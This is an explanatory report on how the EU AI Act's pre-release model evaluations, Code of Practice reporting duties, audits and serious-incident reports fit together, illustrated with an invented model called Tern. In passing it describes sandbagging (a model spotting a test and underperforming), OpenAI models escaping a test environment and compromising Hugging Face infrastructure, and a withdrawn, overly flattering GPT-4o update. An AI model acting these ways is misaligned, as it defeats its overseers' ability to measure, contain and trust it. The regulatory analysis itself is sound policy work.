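# How audit triggers, pre-release evaluations and serious-incident reports connect under the EU AI Act

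## What the EU rules mean by an audit, an evaluation and a serious incident

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on AI that applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with national regulators.

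Under the Act, regulators can learn in three ways that a piece of AI is dangerous. The provider, meaning the company that develops the AI and puts it on the European market under its own name, tests it before release and records the results. Once the AI is in use, the provider has to report serious incidents, a legal term for certain kinds of harm. A regulator or an independent body can also examine the AI or the company behind it. Any such examination can be called an audit, though the law uses the word for only some of them. Whether a warning from one of these mechanisms requires action under another depends on the kind of AI, who supervises it and, for now, the date.

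### Models and systems

The Act has different rules for AI models and AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, while ChatGPT, which puts one of them behind an interface, is a system. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) will typically contain a general-purpose model, and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

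The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk" and on "high-risk" systems. A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to threaten public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the damage could spread at scale through the products that use it. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside check under older EU product law.

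The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This makes it debatable what obligations a company has to regulators while it is still testing a new model in-house.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office, which is legally the same body. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, supervise AI systems by default. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive charge of two groups of systems. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also makes the general-purpose model inside them. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National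 authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

The AI Office supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. An employer who uses ChatGPT or the screening tool at work is a deployer and answers to the national authority. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

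### Tests before release

For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model before and after release, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The counterpart for a high-risk system is the conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently call for a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to check products before sale. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, does its own assessment. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, which often requires a notified body.

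By default, the results mostly stay with the provider. Under the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary 2025 code that model providers can use to show they meet their duties, signatories give general model documentation to the AI Office only on request. National authorities must go through the AI Office to get it, and a request may cover only what is strictly needed at that moment. A national regulator looking into a hiring tool therefore has only an indirect route to facts about another company's model underneath it. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each model.

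### Serious incidents

Under Article 3(49), an incident with an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly" brings about at least one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management or operation, that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights;
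- (d) serious harm to property or to the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), released for consultation that September, is the fullest official interpretation of these terms. It covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes incidents with models.

The draft defines causation broadly. A malfunction can be a misclassification, a marked drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. It counts as the cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have happened without it, and a reasonable likelihood of this is enough. A human decision between the malfunction and the harm does not change this. In one of the Commission's examples, an imaging tool produces a wrong analysis, a physician relies on it, and the patient suffers. The malfunction does not count as the cause if the harm results from use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

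Limb (a) follows medical-device practice. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, and a psychological disease serious enough to prevent significant life activities.

Limb (b) is narrow because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission has in mind the destruction of specialised equipment with no ready replacement, the loss of patient or financial records that nobody can reconstruct, or a substation out of action for years. An AI error that blacked out a region for a day but left the grid intact would probably not qualify. The grid operator might well have to report the same blackout under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which does not require the disruption to be irreversible.

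Limb (c) has the widest wording of the four. It does not contain the word "serious", so read literally it could cover a single unlawful rejection by a credit-scoring system. The Commission's draft guidance would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, covers only *serious* incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive too many reports that call for no action. The practical worry is fair, but the legal argument is weaker because Article 3(49) determines which incidents are serious, and guidance cannot amend it. A provider that follows the draft closely takes some risk that a court will read the limb as written.

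Property damage meets limb (d) if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose, with a minimum threshold of 5% of the purchase price. For environmental damage, the Commission draws on the EU's environmental crime directive, which considers how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

All four parts of the definition require that something has already gone wrong in the world. The OECD, whose framework the Commission tries to match, distinguishes an AI incident, which causes actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which could cause harm. The Act's definition does not cover hazards. If a provider's own tests show before release that a model can help an amateur attack a power grid, that finding is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

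The definition also fits models awkwardly, because it refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 requires providers of *models* with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under Recital 115, providers should report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, which suggests that harm during development counts. But recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

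### Four things that "audit" can mean

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, and it may request access to the model's programming interface or source code. This evaluation differs from the pre-release evaluation that a company runs on its own model.

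Regulators use inspections to check AI systems. National market surveillance authorities draw their powers mainly from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office the same powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. They may also bring in outside auditors. Article 92 contains no comparable right to enter the premises of a company that makes only models.

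A notified body audits a provider's quality management system, the written procedures by which a company designs, tests and monitors its products. For regulated products such as medical devices, the Omnibus corrected Article 43 to make clear that the conformity assessment includes this system. The corrected article also applies the part of Annex VII under which the notified body carries out periodic audits after approval.

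The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent firm each year to check whether they comply with the law. This audit was not designed for AI models, but the preamble to the Omnibus treats it, along with the platform's own risk assessments, as the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system inside such a platform. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

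The last two kinds follow a schedule, regardless of what has happened. An AI Office evaluation or an inspection takes place only if a regulator decides to start one, and a bad test result or an incident report could affect that decision.

| Kind of AI | Who holds the pre-release test results | Who receives serious-incident reports | Who can open an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with systemic risk | Provider; AI Office through the reports of Code signatories, or on request | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | AI Office |
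| High-risk system under national supervision | Provider; a notified body where the law requires one | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, which notifies the Commission | Market surveillance authority; notified body on its own schedule |
| High-risk system whose provider also makes the model | Provider; a notified body acting for the Commission where the law requires one | AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's home state | AI Office |
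| System inside a very large platform | Provider | AI Office, if the system is high-risk | AI Office; an independent auditor yearly under the Digital Services Act |

For high-risk medical devices, the incident column shrinks to limb (c), because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries and deaths.

### The dates after the AI Omnibus

Much of this does not apply yet. The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were member states in setting up their regulators. Parliament and Council therefore postponed the requirements in the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

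High-risk AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, which introduced this delay, also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

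The timetable for models did not change. Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026.

The delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, is in another chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is in the postponed part. On the natural reading, the reporting duty is in force although no system is legally high-risk yet.

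If a high-risk system is on the market before its compliance date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if the provider later makes significant changes to its design. If at least one unit is sold in time, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it unchanged and never have to file an incident report on it. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

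This leaves the Act's strongest link between incident reports and regulatory action largely unused for now. Article 73 requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report, but few such reports can arrive before December 2027. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models are already in use, but Article 92 lets the AI Office decide whether to evaluate a model, and the grounds it lists for an evaluation do not mention incident reports.

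## How test results reach the AI Office before a model is released

Whether the AI Office examines a model depends partly on what it already knows about the model. For the most capable models, much of that information comes through the Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, divided into numbered measures.

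The AI Office usually learns of a model with systemic risk before there is anything to test. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps). Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the European Commission, in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asks them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification needs to include only the estimate and the method behind it. A provider sends test results at this stage only if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then expects actual or forecast benchmark scores.

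The Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle, and so the duty to assess its risks, begins at the start of that training run. This reading would settle much of the debate over whether the Act covers models still in development. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The safety framework and its risk tiers

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for keeping the risks from its models acceptable. The most important part is a set of risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the provider defines mainly by what a model can do, such as attacking a company's network without human help. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier above any the model has reached.

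Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, and may use other criteria for these if tiers are unsuitable.

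Under Measure 1.1, the framework broadly describes the safeguards the provider would need at each tier. It also includes the provider's forecast of when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The forecast is the closest thing in the Code to an early warning, because the AI Office can receive it months before any test confirms the capability.

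The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and every update on the same terms. Every 12 months after release, or sooner if something casts doubt on the framework, the provider reviews it under Measure 1.3 and records any cases where it broke its own rules. Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so the provider doesn't have to share that record unless the AI Office asks for it.

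### Lighter tests during training

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The provider chooses the points and justifies them in its framework. It may define them by time, computing power used so far, stage of development or who has access to the model. The tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the provider tests more widely or in more depth, or carries out a full assessment early.

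The provider does not have to send these results to the AI Office when it gets them. The Commission's guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, so a provider may share them voluntarily.

### The full assessment and the outside evaluators

Before release, the provider has to carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

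Under Appendix 3, testers must draw out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill of a realistic attacker. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they test the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods.

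Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider to test the model. If the provider cannot find any despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The provider can also skip outside tests for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The provider must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been through the full process or have been on the market before the chapter came out. A provider can therefore skip outside tests by comparing a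 new model with an older one that no outsider ever tested, as long as it has no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for providers that search for qualified outside evaluators but find none may matter a good deal in the early years. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that the ecosystem of outside evaluators was still developing, that their methods might at first be inconsistent, and that it would take this into account in enforcement. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office has since held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

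Politics can also limit who tests a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that often tests new models before release, had no early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director wrote that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. An American evaluator can satisfy Appendix 3.5, since the Code has no nationality requirement. But if such restrictions continue, European testers may be unable to test some models until they are released.

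### What a provider has to do when a model crosses a tier

A model that crosses a tier can still go on sale. Measure 4.2 allows the provider to continue developing, selling or using it only after judging the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. In practice, the provider must put in place the safeguards that its framework links to the new tier, then judge the risk again. If the risk is still too high, or is likely to be soon, the provider must take measures before proceeding. These include holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

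The provider makes all these decisions. The AI Office does not approve releases, and no rule triggers an audit when a model crosses a tier. If the AI Office knows the result, it can consider it when deciding whether to evaluate the model under Article 92.

### The Model Report

The AI Office normally learns the result from the Model Report, which the provider has to write before release. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents:

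- 7.1: what the model is, how the provider developed it, how people will use it and how it should behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
- 7.2: why the provider considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that reasoning, and how the provider decided to go ahead;
- 7.3: all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safeguards and their limits, and development plans for the next six months;
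- 7.4: any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for doing without outside evaluators;
- 7.5: anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training method.

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office receives the report "by the time" the model goes on the market, which can mean the day of release. The provider may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. In that case, the provider must send an interim report without delay, but this has to include only what Measures 7.2 and 7.5 require. For about three weeks after release, the AI Office may therefore have the provider's argument that the model is safe but not the test results that support it.

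The provider may redact the report only where national security laws that bind it require redaction. A White House request to keep test results from foreign governments would probably not be enough unless a law required the provider to comply.

### An invented model from training to release

Halvorsen AI, a fictional company that has signed the chapter, is planning Tern, its first model above the threshold. Halvorsen's framework has two cyber tiers. A model reaches tier 1 when it can exploit known flaws on a single machine, which Halvorsen's older models can already do. It reaches tier 2 when it completes an entire attack on a simulated company network without help in at least 20% of attempts. Halvorsen forecasts that it will have a tier 2 model in the second half of 2027.

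At tier 2 the company promises to filter cyber requests, check the identity of users who want the model's full cyber abilities, and more strictly protect the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model). It sets a trigger point at every 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Because the lighter tests are rough, it treats a 10% success rate in them as a warning.

| Date in 2027 | What Halvorsen does | What the AI Office receives |
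|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission, a week after completing its estimate | The estimate of 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the method |
| 12 February | Approves its framework | The full framework by 19 February, with the 20% threshold and the forecast |
| 26 April | Runs an automated test at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP: 7 of 50 attacks succeed (14%) | Nothing |
| 21 June to 16 July | Runs the full assessment: 31 of 100 attacks succeed in its own tests and 38 of 100 in the outside evaluators' tests | Nothing |
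| 19 July to 13 August | Adds the tier 2 safeguards and tests again: 2 of 100 attacks succeed | Nothing |
| 16 August | Decides to release Tern | Nothing |
| 1 September | Releases Tern | The Model Report, or an interim report |
| 22 September | | The full Model Report, if the AI Office accepted a delay |

The April result would probably have been the most useful to a regulator, because it came four months before release and suggested that Tern was heading for tier 2. The result obliged Halvorsen to act, since Measure 4.2 also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. Halvorsen could have limited staff access to the model and started work on the filters before continuing to train, but it did not have to tell the AI Office.

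The April result may not appear in the Model Report either. Measure 7.3 covers results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks", and Halvorsen could reasonably leave out a rough test that better ones had replaced. But Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, which the AI Office can request. The AI Office would at least know what to ask for, because the framework lists the trigger points.

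In September the AI Office learns that Tern crossed tier 2 in July, how the testers established this and how well the safeguards worked. It sees at least five sample transcripts from each relevant evaluation, and any others that materially affect the understanding of a risk. It can ask for more random samples; otherwise, the remaining transcripts stay with Halvorsen and its evaluators.

If Halvorsen had instead decided in August that Tern was too dangerous to sell, it would not have had to send a Model Report, because that duty applies only to models that go on the market. The AI Office would have had the compute estimate and the framework but not the 38%. Halvorsen could have kept using Tern for its own research, provided it judged the risk of that use acceptable under Measure 4.2. The AI Office would then have received the results only if it had requested them, Halvorsen had volunteered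 them, or a serious incident had occurred. Under the Code, the AI Office learns least about models that a company considers too dangerous to release but continues to use itself.

### Updates after release

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must repeat the full assessment and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. New abilities, new uses or better testing methods can provide such grounds, as can a serious incident or a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident). The incident may involve a similar model, including another company's, so an accident at one provider can oblige a competitor to reassess its own model. This is the Code's strongest link from incidents back to testing.

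Most updates to the report only have to be made within "a reasonable amount of time". But if the provider deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers. Suppose Halvorsen wants to let Tern control a user's computer and approves the updated report on 8 November 2027. It could launch the feature that day, but the AI Office might not receive the report until 15 November.

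A provider's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. The provider can skip the update if the model's abilities have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

Some of the new evidence comes from independent evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give an adequate number of them free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The provider can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories. At the group's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office told the companies that data on how people use a model can complement pre-release tests, according to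 the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who signed the chapter and what the others have to show

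The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter makes little practical difference to many of the smaller signatories, because it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter.

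Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). It said the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list of signatories.

Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties under Article 55 as those that have. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, they have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how these companies work. But the deadlines for frameworks and Model Reports come from the Code,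 and the Act sets no equivalent deadlines for them. The Commission says it expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a model with systemic risk, but it does not set a date.

For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. Signing does not prove compliance, and a company can withdraw at any time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, whether they signed or not.

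Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and many of the models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Still, the review suggests that the AI Office will have to request most of what it wants to know about these companies' models.

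### Who decides how much risk is too much

The Code requires providers to assess four specified risks, but each provider decides where the tiers begin and which tests show that a model has reached them. Critics object that a company with a product to sell should not set its own limits. If Halvorsen had set its tier 2 threshold at 50%, Tern, at 38%, would have stayed in tier 1, and the framework would not have required the extra safeguards.

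The published evidence partly supports this criticism. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found low scores and commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. They add that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than those industries. The study covers published frameworks that companies wrote after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and does not assess compliance with the Code. The AI Office may hold more precise versions of these frameworks.

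Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its approach because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. At the July 2026 taskforce meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. While these clauses remain, the AI Office cannot be sure from a framework alone what a provider will do when a model crosses a tier.

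The main argument for letting providers set the thresholds is that nobody yet knows where they should be. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, and a threshold that regulators fixed in 2025 could soon have become too lax or irrelevant. Providers' discretion is also limited, because they have to justify their tiers, add a safety margin, match the state of the art in testing and, in most cases, let outsiders test the model. The AI Office can reject the result, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

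This is a reasonable defence for a young field, but it depends on the AI Office challenging weak thresholds. The Code's standards will not always help it do so, because the drafters define "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as the best methods. The "state of the art" has to go beyond best practice, but companies do much of the research that defines it. The best time for the Office to object is when it receives the framework, which for Tern was more than six months before release, because the model may already be on sale when the Model Report arrives.

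The Commission has begun to influence how companies test their models. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that it had sent safety-related requests for information to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Commission included guidance on how companies should have outside evaluators test their models. Virkkunen warned that competition was now so fierce that companies might release products without enough testing.

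## How a serious incident with a model is reported

After a model's release, the AI Office depends largely on the provider to tell it when something goes wrong. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate".

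The Act does not define undue delay. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a reporting duty as unenforceable in practice if it lacks any of four elements, and finds that Article 55(1)(c) lacks one, a fixed reporting period. The Act provides for fines, but a company that reports after two months can still argue that its delay was justified.

For companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, Commitment 9 adds deadlines, a list of what a report must contain and a rule on keeping records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, calls it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. Companies that did not sign, such as Meta, have only the Act's wording to follow. The AI Office will probably judge their reporting by the Code's deadlines too, but it cannot enforce them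 against these companies.

The chapter's recitals describe a report as "not an admission of wrongdoing". In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital doesn't rule out the AI Office acting on what a report reveals about the company's other duties.

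### How a provider finds out about an incident

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also "consider" the methods the Code suggests for monitoring a model after release, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

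Providers must also help app makers, users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about direct channels to the provider or the authorities. This applies only to "available" channels, so the measure doesn't clearly require a provider to open one.

The drafters wanted providers to keep records before an incident occurs. As Samwald and colleagues explain in the recitals, the relevant information is often dispersed, and systems may have overwritten it by the time a provider hears of the incident. For example, a provider that deletes its usage logs after 30 days may be unable to reconstruct an attack it learns about after 40 days.

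Little is public about how companies report serious incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, looked for serious-incident reporting procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents and had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. The Code does not require companies to publish their procedures, so this finding does not show that any of them broke it.

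### An incident with the invented model

In this fictional example, Halvorsen AI's model Tern has been able to control users' computers since 8 November 2027. Pellworth, a software firm, uses Tern in an IT-support agent that repairs faults on its customers' machines. On Tuesday 16 November, a criminal logs in to Pellworth's service with a stolen password and gets the agent to break into a hospital laboratory's network. The criminal divides the attack into small steps that look like routine maintenance, and Halvorsen's cyber filters miss it. The laboratory cannot release test results until 19 November.

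Pellworth blocks the account on 18 November but does not contact Halvorsen until Tuesday 23 November, when it complains that the filters failed. Halvorsen's engineers find matching requests in their logs the same day and suspect that Tern carried out the attack. On 30 November, the hospital announces that a patient whose results came late spent a week in intensive care.

### What the report contains

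The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with models on 4 November 2025. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting and help providers follow the Code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the template's fields are in line with the information Commitment 9 requires. The table shows what Halvorsen might enter for each of the nine items in Measure 9.2 and how much each item draws on its earlier work on Tern.

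| Item | Halvorsen's entry | When due | Link to earlier tests or the Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 16 to 19 November 2027 | First report | None |
| 2. Harm and victims | Laboratory results stopped for three days | First report | None |
| 3. Chain of events | Stolen password, small steps, break-in, outage | First report | None |
| 4. Model involved | Tern, the version with computer control | First report | Indirect: shows which Model Report to consult |
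| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Halvorsen's and Pellworth's logs | First report | None required, though a provider could add test results |
| 6. Provider's response | Computer control only for customers with verified identities | First report | None required, though a provider could mention a new assessment |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Warn other makers of IT-support agents | First report | None |
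| 8. Root cause | The inputs and outputs, and why the filters missed the attack | Final report, or earlier if available | Partial: covers failures of safeguards that the Model Report describes |
| 9. Patterns from monitoring | Similar attempts, including near misses | Final report, or earlier if available | Monitoring after release, but not tests before it |

The provider reports what it knows and notes which items are missing. It must give more detail for more severe incidents, and may redact information only where other EU law requires it to.

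None of the nine items refers to the Model Report or to earlier test results. Halvorsen updated its Model Report on 8 November, before it launched computer control, and must have argued there that Tern's safeguards would still work. The incident suggests that this argument was wrong, but Halvorsen could complete every item without mentioning it. The root-cause item comes closest, because Halvorsen has to explain how the criminal got around the filters, but it doesn't have to say whether its testers had tried the same method.

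This gap is small for signatories of the Code, because the AI Office already has their Model Reports and can make the comparison itself. It matters more for a company that has not signed, since the AI Office may not have any test results for its model. The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a more direct link because it includes a question on whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment.

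The high-risk form also has boxes to mark a report as initial, follow-up or final. act legal remarks that one would expect the template for models to have them too, since providers have to report in stages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "end date" on the Commission's incident forms could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. These dates would differ in the Tern case, because the laboratory was working again on 19 November but the weakness in the filters remained.

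### The deadlines

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. Under Measure 9.3 it is:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

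Each reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough, so the provider cannot wait for proof that the model caused the harm. The Code specifies "business days" elsewhere, so these periods appear to include weekends and holidays. Providers can miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

Halvorsen becomes aware of Tern's involvement on 23 November and treats the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. It files its first report on Friday 26 November, two days early.

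| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First report, if the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | 2 days | 25 November 2027 |
| First report for the cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 28 November 2027, a Sunday |
| First report, if a death had been the first known harm | 10 days | 3 December 2027 |
| First report, if harm to health had been the first known harm | 15 days | 8 December 2027 |
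| Intermediate reports | At least every four weeks after the first report | 24 December 2027 and 21 January 2028 |
| Halvorsen finishes its corrective measures and approves the updated Model Report | No fixed deadline | 31 January 2028 |
| AI Office receives the updated Model Report | 5 business days after approval | 7 February 2028 |
| Final incident report | 60 days after the incident is resolved | 31 March 2028 |
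| Halvorsen may delete its records | At least 5 years after the later of the incident and the document | 31 March 2033 for a final report of that date |

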